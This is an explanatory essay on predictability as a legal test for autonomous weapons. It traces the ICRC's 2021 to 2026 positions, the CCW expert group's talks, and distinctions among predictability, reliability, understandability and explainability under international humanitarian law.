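# Predictability as a test of lawful autonomous weapons: the ICRC position, the UN expert talks and machine discretion

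## What are autonomous weapons, and which laws of war apply to them?

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once a person has activated it, selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention. The definition depends only on what the weapon does, so it covers both a sea mine that explodes on contact with a hull and a drone that circles over a battlefield until its software recognises a tank and attacks it. Some of these weapons use artificial intelligence, but many do not. United Nations documents call them lethal autonomous weapon systems, or LAWS.

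Apart from the treaties on mines, no treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. International humanitarian law (IHL), which governs how wars are fought, still applies to them, and the states that discuss them at the UN agree that it does. Those states disagree about predictability, meaning how far people can anticipate a weapon's behaviour and effects before and during use. In May 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes and interprets IHL, asked states to ban autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. In September 2026 a UN group of government experts agreed a text on these weapons that does not contain the word "predictable". Both positions start from how the weapons work and from a few older rules.

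### One use, step by step

Suppose a commander wants to destroy the enemy's air-defence radars and launches a loitering munition, a small armed aircraft that circles over an area and dives into a target when its sensors find one. The commander is the user, the person who decides to activate the weapon. Humans make every choice up to the launch, and the commander chooses the munition, the area it will search and how long it will stay in the air.

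The munition's sensors then begin to scan. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a 2025 ICRC position paper, lists heat, light, movement, shape, speed, weight, sound and electromagnetic signals among the things such sensors may measure. This munition has a receiver that picks up radar emissions. Software compares each reading with a target profile, a general description of a type of target. For a radar the profile might be a pattern of pulses, and for an armoured vehicle a shape together with a heat signature. When a reading matches the profile, the munition dives and explodes without anyone approving the strike.

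A target profile describes a class of things, so anything that produces a matching reading will trigger the weapon, including objects nobody considered when writing the profile.

When activating the munition, the commander knows what kind of object it will look for, where and for how long. They do not know which radar it will hit, when or where, so they cannot know who will be nearby. The ICRC based its 2021 position on this gap, noting that the user "does not choose, or even know" the specific target or the precise time and place of the strike. If the weapon can strike more than once, the commander also does not know how many strikes it will make.

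Many modern weapons fall outside the definition. A remotely piloted drone does because its pilot picks the target, and so does a missile that homes in on a vehicle someone has already selected. The definition also excludes weapons that only steer themselves, and the ICRC excludes software that only advises a human on what to attack. The *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* (2025), the UN experts' working draft, states that a weapon can still qualify when a person sets the general parameters of the target. Ships' guns that automatically shoot down incoming missiles already fit the definition, at least in some modes.

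### The rules an attack has to satisfy

Most of the relevant rules appear in the *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949*, a 1977 treaty known as Additional Protocol I. Its basic rule, distinction, requires the parties to a conflict to distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. An object is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time.

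Some objects, such as warships, meet that test by their nature, and others only through their use. The ICRC illustrates the difference by noting that a merchant ship is unlikely to match the target profile of an enemy submarine, while a profile for utility trucks taken over by enemy soldiers will also match similar trucks full of fleeing civilians. A requisitioned civilian vehicle is a lawful target only while it serves the enemy's military action.

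The proportionality rule in IHL prohibits an attack if the civilian harm that the attacker may expect is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate. A strike on a radar on an empty hilltop may be lawful and a strike on the same model beside an apartment block unlawful, yet both radars can send an identical signal to the munition's receiver. How to assess military advantage is contested. Several states, including the United States and the United Kingdom, assess the advantage of an attack as a whole, and the ICRC accepts that strikes on several radars may count together when they serve one larger attack on an air-defence system. Otherwise, the user has to weigh each strike separately.

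The rule on precautions in attack also requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify their targets, choose means that minimise civilian harm, warn civilians where circumstances permit, and cancel or suspend an attack that turns out to be unlawful. If a commander could do the job with either the loitering munition or a piloted drone, the rule may require the drone, because its operator can break off the attack when a family walks into view. In the ICRC's view, a built-in safeguard, such as a mechanism that switches the weapon off after a set time, does not fulfil the duty to take precautions by itself.

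The argument about predictability leans most heavily on the ban on indiscriminate attacks. Under Article 51(4) of the Protocol an attack is indiscriminate in any of three cases:

- the attacker does not direct it at a specific military objective;
- the attacker uses a method or means of combat that nobody can direct at a specific military objective;
- the attacker uses a method or means whose effects nobody can limit as the law requires.

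The ICRC's example of an indiscriminate attack with an autonomous weapon is activating one to target troop carriers in an area where civilian vehicles could reasonably be expected to trigger it. The ICRC also considers it indiscriminate to activate a weapon without knowing what else might trigger it. Some weapons are indiscriminate by nature because they cannot comply with the law in their normal or expected circumstances of use, and these are always unlawful. Other weapons can be used lawfully in some places but would make an attack indiscriminate in others.

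The case of effects that nobody can limit is the least precise of the three. The ICRC's *Definition of Indiscriminate Attacks*, part of its study of customary law, notes that the wording leaves open what the limits are. State practice points to weapons whose effects escape control in time and space. The study cites the example of biological weapons from a United States Air Force manual. Someone can aim a pathogen at a barracks but cannot stop it from spreading. Whether unpredictable software belongs in the same category is a matter of interpretation.

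Article 36 of the Protocol requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. If a government buys a munition whose software keeps learning after delivery, its lawyers can assess the version delivered, but the ICRC reads Article 36 as requiring a new review if the way the munition selects targets later changes.

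The United States and India are among the states that have not joined the Protocol, so the treaty does not bind them. They are bound, where it applies, by customary international law, the rules that arise from what states generally do and accept as legally binding. The ICRC concludes that the three-part definition of indiscriminate attacks is customary law in both wars between states and civil wars, and it cites US and Indian practice in support. Its researchers found no official practice to the contrary. Only France voted against Article 51 at the conference that adopted the Protocol, arguing that the complexity of its fourth paragraph would hamper defence against an invader, and it later ratified the treaty without a reservation on the point. By contrast, the ICRC describes legal review under Article 36 as an obligation of the states that are party to the Protocol.

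### Why the user has to forecast

None of these rules contains the word "predictable". Prediction enters through the moment at which someone has to apply them.

Every attacker has to predict the effects of an attack to some degree, and the proportionality rule explicitly concerns expected harm. An artillery officer who fires at a bridge estimates where the shells will land and who will be nearby, but the officer has chosen the bridge and can assess its current state. The commander with the loitering munition has to judge a strike on a radar they have not identified, at a time they do not know.

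They also have to make this judgement before activating the weapon. IHL places its duties on people, and Article 57 of the Protocol applies to those who "plan or decide upon an attack". The ICRC infers that no one can hand the legal judgement to a machine, and an autonomous weapon, by definition, selects and strikes targets without a person once activated. The user must therefore be satisfied beforehand that every strike the weapon might carry out would be lawful, whatever triggers it, anywhere in the area and at any time while the weapon is active, including after any changes the user could reasonably foresee between launch and strike.

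For the radar hunt, this means asking whether a civilian airport in the search area has a radar resembling the enemy's, which enemy radars stand near houses, and whether a mobile one could be driven into a village within the next six hours. Each additional hour or kilometre adds more questions, which is why the ICRC holds that the exercise is possible only under strict constraints on the targets, the area and the duration. The answers are forecasts, so the soundness of the legal judgement depends on their accuracy.

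Lawyers disagree about when an attack with an autonomous weapon begins, and about whether a weapon that strikes five times has carried out one attack or five. The ICRC argues that each selection and strike is a separate attack, and that all of them begin when someone activates the weapon. It points to the CCW's amended protocol on landmines, under which several rules that usually govern attacks apply from the moment someone lays the mine. If an attack instead began when the sensor found a match, the rules would apply at a moment when no person need be judging anything. That is a strong reason for the ICRC's reading if the judgement must be human, as the UN expert group accepted in 2019 when it called human judgement "essential" to lawful use.

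Human supervision makes it less important to foresee a weapon's effects before activation. According to the ICRC, human operators supervise almost all autonomous weapons now in service and can intervene, and the duty to cancel an unlawful attack continues after launch. An operator who sees a bus approaching can stop an attack that was based on a wrong forecast. This requires a working link and enough time to react, and a weapon that defends a ship against missiles may leave very little of either. When an operator can do little after activation, more depends on what they could foresee.

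After activation, the weapon also selects which of the possible targets to strike. In ordinary speech, discretion is the freedom to choose, on one's own judgement, between courses of action that the rules allow. Commanders have considerable discretion, for example when they weigh expected harm against military advantage. The hardest questions in the debate are whether a weapon's selection of a target counts as discretion, and whether a weapon that must be predictable could have any discretion at all.

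### Where states argue about it

The ICRC, founded in 1863, works to protect the victims of war, and the Geneva Conventions originated with it. Many of the applications of IHL described above are the ICRC's own readings, which governments take seriously but are not bound to follow.

The main forum for states to discuss autonomous weapons is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that bans or restricts weapons with indiscriminate or needlessly cruel effects. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, describes it as a framework to which the parties can add protocols on particular weapons. There are five so far, and the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers banned a weapon before anyone had used it. The Convention now has 128 parties, and The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) gives the same number of countries for the September agreement.

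The parties decide by consensus, which means that no state formally objects, as Ebo and Prizeman (2026) explain in *Revisiting consensus in multilateral disarmament negotiations*. A state that disagrees may still let a text pass and put its reservations on record. A single objection is enough to stop a decision, so critics call the rule a veto. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), the organisation's deputy crisis director blames years of stalemate largely on states that used the rule to block progress. Ebo and Prizeman also credit the rule with keeping militarily significant states in the negotiations.

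Since 2017 the CCW's parties have discussed autonomous weapons in a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), whose members speak for their governments. The group's Dutch chair reports in the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* that the group adopted its elements for a possible instrument by consensus on 4 September 2026. A News reported that the parties renewed the group's mandate that November for 2027 and 2028, without deciding whether the instrument will be legally binding.

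The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) supplies studies to these talks but has no vote in them. For the 2026 sessions it prepared a field manual. UNODA describes the manual as a set of realistic scenarios on land, at sea and in the air, each with questions that help states work out how IHL would apply.

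## Why did the ICRC call for a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons?

From 2015 the ICRC urged states to agree limits on autonomous weapons, but it left open whether these should be treaty rules, policy standards or shared practices. On 12 May 2021 Peter Maurer, then president of the ICRC, told diplomats that they should be new, legally binding rules, which would both clarify how existing law constrains these weapons and add to it. The ICRC (2021) published its position with a background paper explaining the reasoning. It recommended:

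- a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons, meaning those designed or used so that their "effects cannot be sufficiently understood, predicted and explained";
- a ban on autonomous weapons that anyone designs or uses to apply force against people;
- limits on all other autonomous weapons, covering the types of target, the duration, area and scale of use, the situations of use, and the operators' ability to supervise the weapon and switch it off in time.

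Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, considered the ICRC's approach nuanced. It drew on the positions of both campaigners, some of whom wanted a total ban, and the United States government, which wanted states to comply with the existing laws of war. In Defense One's *Red Cross Calls for More Limits on Autonomous Weapons* (2021), Scharre predicted that if the recommendations gained support, states would start arguing about what counts as an "unpredictable autonomous weapon".

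### What the wording covers

The words "designed or used" cover two cases. In the first, nobody can foresee a weapon's effects even in the circumstances it was built for. In the second, a commander uses a well-understood weapon in a place where its effects are no longer foreseeable. For example, a commander using the radar-hunting munition over open sea may be able to list every radar that could trigger it, but probably cannot do so over a port full of merchant ships. The ban would forbid using the munition there without forbidding the weapon itself. The two cases correspond to existing legal rules against weapons that are indiscriminate by nature and against indiscriminate attacks.

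Judging the second kind of failure requires detailed knowledge of the weapon. The ICRC expects users to know how darkness, weather and enemy countermeasures affect the sensors, and it compares this with the knowledge needed to use ordinary guided bombs. A commander who drops a laser-guided bomb needs to know that a smoke screen can defeat the laser.

A weapon's "effects" are what it hits, when and where, and whom it harms. These depend on the surroundings as much as on the weapon itself, so even a simple weapon can have unforeseeable effects. The engineer who built a pressure mine knows exactly how the fuse works, but nobody can predict who will step on it.

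In 2021 the ICRC attached no number or test to the word "sufficiently", which sets the threshold. The background paper comes closest to a test with its example of users who "could not reasonably anticipate what would trigger" a strike. In its 2024 *Submission on Autonomous Weapon Systems to the United Nations Secretary-General*, the ICRC wrote that users must be able to predict effects "with a reasonable degree of certainty". Both phrases depend on what a reasonable commander would foresee. In *Autonomous weapons* (2021), a statement to the GGE that August, the ICRC described its recommendations as "not ready-made treaty text" and left the finer details to states.

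The lawyers who review an autonomous weapon and the commanders who use it have to understand it in advance. The user has to predict its effects when activating it. After a strike, someone has to be able to explain why it hit a particular person or object, because otherwise nobody can be held to account for a violation.

The 2021 wording does not make clear whether a weapon falls under the ban when it fails one of these requirements or only when it fails all three. The treaty language that the ICRC proposed in 2024 would ban any autonomous weapon that fails even one. A munition whose error rate engineers have measured thoroughly, but whose individual strikes they cannot explain, would be predictable in the everyday sense and still fall under the ban on "unpredictable" weapons.

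### Which weapons the ICRC had in mind

The background paper singles out two kinds of system. One has opaque software, typically because it relies on machine learning, so nobody can follow how it gets from sensor data to a strike. The other changes during use, for example because it keeps learning and alters its own targeting parameters.

The autonomous weapons that the ICRC listed as already in use were mostly ship and base defences against missiles, similar defences on tanks, and some munitions that attack radars, vehicles or warships. Armed forces generally used them against military objects, briefly, away from civilians and under supervision. The ICRC feared a trend towards weapons that would depend more on artificial intelligence, attack a wider variety of targets, roam over larger areas for longer, and operate in cities without effective supervision.

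The ICRC also pointed out that some existing weapons could become autonomous with little technical change. Remote-controlled "sentry guns" on certain borders already picked out human targets by themselves and waited for a person to authorise fire. A software upgrade, or only a change of doctrine, could remove the need for that authorisation, and commercial developers had already offered autonomous versions.

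### From unpredictable to indiscriminate

The ICRC did not base this ban only on the danger of unpredictable weapons. It argued that such weapons are indiscriminate, which connects the ban to law that states already accept. The argument has five steps:

1. The user must direct every attack at a specific military objective and limit its effects as IHL requires.
2. To direct an attack or limit its effects, the user must be able to anticipate what will trigger a strike.
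3. With some autonomous weapons, the user cannot reasonably anticipate this.
4. The user of such a weapon therefore cannot direct it or limit its effects.
5. A weapon for which this holds in its normal or expected circumstances of use is indiscriminate by nature, and customary law prohibits it.

In 2025 the ICRC compared the use of an unpredictable autonomous weapon to "blind firing". Someone who shoots into the dark may hit only soldiers, but the attack is still unlawful because they did not aim at anything.

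The legal argument depends mostly on step 2. In its 2024 submission, the ICRC derived the need for foresight from the wording of the rules. The proportionality rule explicitly mentions expected harm, but the rule on indiscriminate attacks covers only whether an attacker can "direct" a weapon and "limit" its effects, so the need for foresight there is inferred.

Opaque software does not always make an attack indiscriminate. If a navy launches a munition with such software into a closed stretch of ocean containing only enemy warships, and sets it to shut down after ten minutes, nobody can say which ship it will attack or why. Yet the user has limited its effects, because everything it could hit is a lawful target. The ICRC could answer that this user has foreseen what matters legally, which is that no possible strike would be unlawful. I think that answer succeeds, but it depends on the absence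 of civilians and not on the software. The ICRC's argument therefore shows that using an opaque weapon near civilians is indiscriminate. To condemn the weapon itself, the ICRC also has to assume that its normal or expected circumstances of use include places where it could strike civilians.

Step 3 also needs support in the case of machine learning. The background paper describes machine learning as making it extremely difficult to understand, and therefore to predict and explain, the process by which a weapon functions, whatever its surroundings. But understanding a process is different from foreseeing its effects. Doctors prescribe some drugs whose mechanism nobody fully understands, because trials have shown what they do. If testing can do the same for an opaque weapon, which is a separate and difficult question, opacity alone would not make the weapon's effects unforeseeable.

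The ICRC's 2025 argument about swarms, groups of weapons that coordinate with one another, has a similar gap. A complex swarm's behaviour may emerge from interactions among its members, so people can describe its performance only as probabilities that depend on the expected conditions. The ICRC found it "difficult to accept" that a commander could reasonably anticipate the effects, and it concluded that such weapons, when based on machine learning, would likely be indiscriminate by nature. But artillery crews also work with probabilities, since shells scatter around the aiming point in a known pattern. The stronger objection is that an estimate that holds only in the conditions the designers foresaw is of little use when an enemy is trying to create different ones.

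### Why the ICRC does not ban every autonomous weapon

The proposed ban covers only some autonomous weapons, although all of them seem unpredictable because no user knows the exact target, time and place of a strike. The background paper accepts that "a degree of unpredictability is inherent" in these weapons.

A commander who launches a radar-hunting munition does not know which radar it will strike, but does know that any transmitter whose pulses match its target profile can trigger it. The commander can find out which transmitters in the area match and keep the munition away if one belongs to an airport. Suppose another munition recognises military vehicles with software trained on thousands of photographs. It found the tanks in every test, but nobody knows which features of the images it relies on. Its user cannot tell whether a combine harvester might also trigger it, and so does not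 know what to look for in the area.

The user of an autonomous weapon may have a list of its possible targets but not know which one it will hit. The ICRC considers activating a weapon without such a list an indiscriminate attack.

The ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019), a working paper for the GGE, makes an earlier version of this distinction, between predictability in a broad sense, knowing the outcome, and in a narrow sense, knowing the process by which the system carries out its task. All autonomous systems are somewhat unpredictable in the broad sense because their environment triggers them. Complex software, especially machine learning, adds unpredictability in the narrow sense. Later writers similarly distinguish technical from operational predictability.

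Outcomes are less uncertain when a weapon searches a smaller area and spends less time in the air, so the ICRC wants to limit both for permitted weapons. These limits do not make opaque software easier to understand, so the ICRC wants to ban weapons that depend on it.

The proposed ban also covers a transparent weapon used where its effects cannot be foreseen. In such cases, permitted and forbidden uses differ in degree, and only the word "sufficiently" marks the difference. The ICRC also concedes that even when a weapon is sufficiently predictable and attacks only objects, its user cannot be sure of the final target or the incidental harm.

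### If the law already forbids these weapons, why add a ban?

Opponents of a treaty can use the ICRC's argument against a ban. If unpredictable weapons are indiscriminate, the law already prohibits them and a new ban adds nothing. States that take the law seriously would reject such a weapon on review, and the others would ignore the new treaty too.

The ICRC accepts that existing law already limits autonomous weapons. It wrote in 2021 that certain autonomous weapons "would be inherently indiscriminate" and therefore unlawful under existing rules. In 2025 it added that rigorous legal reviews should already lead states to impose many of the limits it recommends.

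The ICRC's main reply is that states do not agree on what the existing rules require of autonomous weapons, and each state reviews its own weapons. An explicit ban would settle which weapons count as indiscriminate. In a report published the month after the ICRC's announcement, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2021) found that states and independent experts still disputed how, and how far, existing rules limit autonomous weapons.

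Like the ICRC, the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an official advisory body, thought that general rules leave too much room for interpretation. As an analysis in Just Security pointed out, the commission feared that adversaries would interpret existing legal obligations differently. It recommended that the United States develop international standards of practice. Unlike the ICRC, however, it opposed a treaty, because states had no agreed definition of autonomous weapons, could not easily verify compliance and might face adversaries who cheated.

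The ICRC also wants specific rules soon because it fears that, without them, armed forces will develop practices that gradually weaken existing legal protections. In its short advocacy paper *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026), the ICRC tells governments that clear rules would spare developers costly redesigns and reduce their legal risks.

The history of landmine law gives this reply some support. Additional Protocol I already banned indiscriminate attacks when states adopted special rules on landmines in 1980. They tightened those rules in 1996, and in 1997 most states went further and banned mines that a person sets off. States would not have needed these additional rules if the general ban had been enough.

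The reply still leaves the ICRC to choose whether the ban should only clarify the rule on indiscriminate attacks or add to it. A ban that only clarifies the rule is useful only if it is more precise, and "sufficiently" is hardly more precise than "indiscriminate". The 2024 treaty language is more precise because it specifies what the user must know, in particular the conditions that will trigger the weapon. It would also forbid states to develop, produce, stockpile or transfer such weapons, whereas the existing rule covers only attacks.

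But if that language forbids an opaque munition even over the empty stretch of ocean, it goes beyond the ban on indiscriminate attacks and needs a further justification. The need to explain a strike afterwards could provide one, since investigators may have to establish why a weapon hit a ship that nobody expected to be there. States can accept the argument about indiscriminate effects without accepting this argument about accountability.

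### Why predictability was not enough

A predictable weapon could still kill people unlawfully. If a gun fires at every human-sized source of heat in a field, its user knows that it will shoot even a wounded soldier crawling towards a medic. The ban on unpredictable weapons would not necessarily cover this gun, so the ICRC proposed a separate ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

Part of the ICRC's reasoning is legal. Most tanks remain military objectives from one hour to the next, but a person's status can change within seconds. IHL protects soldiers who surrender or whose wounds leave them defenceless, and it protects civilians unless and for as long as they take a direct part in hostilities. The ICRC argues that no target profile can capture these conditions. A civilian who steals weapons from a military base to sell for personal gain remains protected, but one who steals them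 to help the enemy is a lawful target during the theft. A sensor would register the same movements in both cases. States disagree even on the meaning of a white flag. According to the 2025 paper, Belgium and France are among those that treat it as a sign of surrender, while the United States and Canada treat it as a request to negotiate.

This is also a problem of prediction, but of the people in the field rather than the machine. A user may know how the gun will react to a raised arm without knowing who will raise one, or why. The ICRC found it "difficult to envisage realistic combat situations" in which using autonomous weapons against people would not pose a significant risk of violating the law. That wording leaves room for an exception, such as a remote position where only active combatants could be present, so the legal argument alone does not justify a total ban.

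The ICRC's ethical objection is that killing people because sensor data matched a profile removes human agency and moral responsibility from the decision and denies the dignity of those killed. Such killing also removes restraint, since a soldier may decide not to shoot even when the law would allow it. Better software or more testing would not answer this objection. People who think dignity depends on the outcome rather than the process will find it less convincing.

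Supporters of autonomous weapons reply that machines might follow IHL better than frightened or angry soldiers. The ICRC rejects this comparison because humans are responsible in both cases. It instead compares people who use weapons against targets they have chosen with people who use weapons against targets they have not specifically chosen, and argues that autonomy makes the existing difficulties worse. The ICRC fairly corrects the idea that machines take over soldiers' legal duties, but its argument is about how the weapons work, and settling which practice would harm fewer civilians would take evidence.

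The ICRC also presented the ban as consistent with military practice. It wrote in 2021 that, apart from landmines, it knew of no autonomous weapons in use against people. A week later, *ICRC calls for new legal rules on autonomous weapons*, by the weapons campaign group Article 36, drew attention to a UN panel's report on the fighting in Libya in 2020. The panel had written that drones or autonomous weapons "hunted down" retreating fighters. The "or" makes it unclear whether an autonomous weapon attacked a person there, but the report already cast some doubt on the ICRC's description of current practice.

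### How the position changed between 2019 and 2026

The ICRC's ideas about predictability grew partly out of its study of civilian machines. In June 2018 it met independent experts in robotics and artificial intelligence, and its 2019 working paper drew on that meeting. According to the paper, standards for industrial robots, aircraft autopilots and self-driving cars set strict requirements for predictability and reliability. They also require human supervision with a way to intervene, or a fail-safe, and limit where and how the machine may operate.

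The comparison supports the ICRC because industry demands all this even of machines that are not meant to hurt anyone. Predictability is also one safeguard among several in industry, and the ICRC's 2021 position kept that structure by combining a ban on unpredictable weapons with limits on other autonomous weapons. The comparison is a weaker guide to what is achievable, because the makers of an autopilot do not usually face an opponent trying to fool it, while war brings hacking, false signals and decoys.

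In 2019 the ICRC doubted that autonomous weapons could comply with IHL except in "the narrowest of scenarios and the simplest of environments". It asked states to agree on the type and degree of human control, but did not yet propose a ban on unpredictable weapons. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2020), which the ICRC wrote with SIPRI, proposed controls on the weapon, its environment and its supervision that would reduce unpredictability or compensate for it. In 2021 the ICRC moved from proposing ways to manage unpredictability to calling for a ban on weapons that were too unpredictable.

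The ICRC's 2021 formula concerned a weapon's effects. Its 2024 submission required the user to understand, predict and explain how the weapon functions and, separately, to predict and limit its effects. The ICRC also referred to machine learning more directly after 2021. In a 2024 speech published by the ICRC, its president said that force must not be "controlled by opaque machine learning algorithms".

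The October 2025 position paper splits the ban in two, which makes the legal basis of each half clearer. One prohibition covers weapons whose design makes their effects unforeseeable. The other covers any use in which the user cannot foresee the effects well enough to be reasonably satisfied that the attack will not be indiscriminate. The paper also lists weapons that incorporate machine learning, along with certain swarms, as likely examples of unpredictable weapons. Many current object-recognition systems depend on machine learning, so the ban reaches much further than one on weapons that rewrite their own targeting rules.

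The ICRC reissued the paper in an edition dated December 2025, which it posted online in March 2026 with a new executive summary. The main text describes opacity as making a weapon indiscriminate by nature, while the ICRC wrote more cautiously in the summary that opacity "potentially renders" weapons indiscriminate by nature. The summary also refers to weapons whose functioning and effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict "or" explain, where the main text has "and". Read literally, the summary's wording would cover only weapons that fail on all three counts. Since the main text did not change, this is probably loose drafting and not a new position.

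By August 2026 the ICRC was willing to accept a text without a separate ban on unpredictable weapons. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), it endorsed the draft then before the GGE as a strong enough basis for negotiating a treaty. That draft prohibited the use of weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit as IHL requires. It listed predictability, along with reliability, traceability and explainability, among the requirements for a weapon's operation and functioning. The ICRC read the prohibition and these requirements together as putting the law on indiscriminate weapons and attacks into practice, and it urged states to keep both.

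The additions the ICRC requested concerned other parts of its 2021 position. It asked states to ban weapons that are triggered by a person's presence, proximity or contact, or whose target profile represents people, and to limit the targets of all other autonomous weapons to objects that are military objectives by nature. Besides its legal and ethical reasons for banning weapons that target people, it had added the danger that these weapons would spread to police forces, armed groups and criminals. It asked states only to keep what the draft already contained on predictability. Within weeks, the GGE adopted a text that did not include the word "predictability".

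## What does it mean for a weapon to be predictable?

When the ICRC asked states to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons, experts were already using the word "predictable" in several senses. UNIDIR had tried to separate them less than a year earlier, in a study by its researcher Arthur Holland Michel, published in September 2020 while the GGE was in session in Geneva. UNIDIR's *Mystery Machines* (2020), the press release for the study, described "significant ambiguity" about what it means for an intelligent system to be predictable or understandable. It was also unclear how to measure or enforce the appropriate level of either quality.

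### The UNIDIR study

*The Black Box, Unlocked* (Holland Michel, 2020) starts from the premise that artificial intelligence should be predictable, meaning that it does what people expect, and understandable, meaning that it does so for intelligible reasons. The "black box" of the title is a system whose inputs and outputs people can observe but whose inner workings they cannot follow.

The study also distinguishes two kinds of predictability. Technical predictability is how consistently a system performs its function as it did in testing. Operational predictability is how far the user can anticipate what the system will do in the actual place, time and circumstances of use.

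A weapon can be technically predictable but operationally unpredictable. Suppose a munition attacks the hottest engine it can find inside a search area, and does so in combat just as it did in every trial. A user who does not know which engines are running in that area cannot say whether the munition will attack a tank or a bus.

More rarely, a weapon no longer performs as it did in testing, but its user can still foresee everything that matters to the law. Suppose a navy fires an ageing torpedo, whose seeker has become erratic since its trials, into the closed stretch of ocean that holds only enemy warships. The torpedo will hit either a warship or nothing.

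Engineers can gather evidence of technical predictability by comparing trials on a test range. Evidence of operational predictability must include facts about the place where the commander will use the weapon, which engineers usually cannot collect in advance.

Software that has learned from examples can make a weapon harder to predict, because it does worse when it meets things unlike those examples. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) gives the example of a targeting model that learned in forests and misidentifies vehicles in the desert. Tests done only in forests would not reveal the problem. UNIDIR's *AI in the Military Domain* (2025) likewise attributes unpredictable and potentially harmful outcomes to poor, scarce or biased data.

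Parts that work well separately can also interact badly. *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand, 2021), a digest of the institute's research for the GGE, warns of hidden interactions inside a weapon, or between it and other systems, that create feedback loops. It considers these more likely where the software relies on machine learning. For example, two drones that each treat the other's alerts as evidence could reinforce a false alarm until both attack.

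Testing helps less with weapons that keep learning after delivery, one of the two kinds of system that worried the ICRC in 2021. Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* contrasts them with static systems, which learn from fixed data and which developers can test in known scenarios before release. An enemy can also use camouflage, deception or electronic warfare to distort what a weapon learns after delivery.

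Users can make a weapon more predictable by limiting where it operates, what it carries and which functions it performs. How understandable it is depends on the people involved as well as on the software. An engineer who wrote the code may understand the weapon much better than a tired gunner with two days' training. More training for the gunner would make the weapon more understandable without any change to its software.

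Spazian and colleagues therefore concluded that predictability and understandability "are not static or universally measurable qualities". A manufacturer could not list a predictability rating alongside a weapon's weight and range, because the rating would change with the buyer and the battlefield. They also wrote of the "inherently unpredictable and uninterpretable character of autonomous weapons", which is too sweeping, because a naval gun that fires at anything approaching above a set speed is an autonomous weapon that its crew can easily interpret.

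Holland Michel examined what predictability and understandability contribute before, during and after a system's use. The ICRC asks for a forecast before the attack and an explanation after it. During the attack, an operator who can intervene has to understand what the weapon is doing quickly enough to stop it. For the period after the attack, Spazian and colleagues add the question of whether those responsible had reasonably anticipated its effects. A weapon that hits the right target for reasons nobody can reconstruct would cause no trouble before or during the attack, but might cause a good deal afterwards.

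*UNIDIR New Report on the Predictability and Understandability in Military AI*, a short summary of the study, lists its five proposals:

- adopt a common vocabulary for predictability and understandability;
- examine how civilian fields deal with them;
- study what determines the appropriate level of each;
- develop standard metrics for grading them;
- assess whether training and testing can give people a sound understanding of AI and prepare them for its unpredictability.

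The proposal for standard metrics is in some tension with the finding that neither quality can be measured universally. A metric could still be used to compare two munitions in the same desert with the same crew, but how far such comparisons can be extended depends on testing.

### Reliability, understandability and explainability

Reliability is how often a system does what it is meant to do. A rifle with misaligned sights that always shoots a hand's width to the left is unreliable but predictable, and a soldier who knows about the fault can aim to the right. A munition that destroys an enemy vehicle in 99 out of 100 launches is reliable, but its user may have no idea which vehicle it will destroy, or what it will do when it fails.

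For a long time, reliability was a sufficient standard for engineers. In *Predictability and Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)*, a 2016 essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), the ethicist Wendell Wallach argued that people needed a definition of predictability only because the traditional standards no longer sufficed for increasingly autonomous machines. A person who picks the target mostly needs to know how often the weapon works. A weapon that selects its own targets can work as designed and still hit the wrong one, for example by destroying a civilian airport's radar because the pulses match its target profile.

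Wallach's essay treats predictability as a matter of degree, in theory expressible as a probability. It defines a predictable weapon as one that behaves as anticipated, with the intended result, within the tasks its designers set. This definition includes reliability. The rifle with crooked sights would count as unpredictable because its shots don't have the intended result, even though its owner knows where every one will land. Reliability and predictability are worth keeping separate because the remedies differ. An unreliable weapon needs repair, but a commander can often make an unpredictable one predictable by using it somewhere else.

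Reliability also varies from place to place. *Reliability Standards for Autonomous Weapons* argues that reliability assessments will seldom justify approving or rejecting a weapon for all uses, and are more useful for deciding where and how armies may use it.

Mine-detection dogs show that a system can be predictable without being understandable. A handler knows that a trained dog will sit down when it smells explosive, and trusts their life to it, though nobody can state exactly how the dog tells that smell from others. A neural network, software that learns its own rules from examples, can be predictable in the same way. A munition that dives at the hottest engine is the reverse, since anyone can understand its rule but its user cannot name its next target.

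Understanding a weapon matters even when predictions about it have been good, because a track record covers only the conditions already tried. The munition that found every tank in testing, for example, might still have attacked a combine harvester. The Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026) raises the related question, for military lawyers, of whether an AI process can count as discriminating if nobody can explain its outcome. Results can show that the process has distinguished lawful from unlawful targets so far, and an explanation would add a reason to expect it to continue.

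Explainability concerns whether anyone can give an intelligible account of how a system reaches its outputs. In *Through a Glass, Darkly*, Marijan (2025) distinguishes it from interpretability. Marijan uses explainability to mean that there is a clear technical account of the system, which need not cover every calculation. Interpretability means that the people operating the system understand how it works and why it made certain decisions. Interpretability in this sense is close to what Holland Michel calls understandability.

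People can have an explanation of a weapon's software without understanding the software. Engineers sometimes train a simple model, such as a short decision tree, to imitate the outputs of an opaque one, then use the simple model's rules to explain the opaque model. Marijan points out that these stand-ins are approximations, and reports that some scholars call the result "ersatz understanding". A stand-in might show that a weapon's software attacks things with tracks and a turret. That explanation could fit every trial, and the software could still later attack something with neither.

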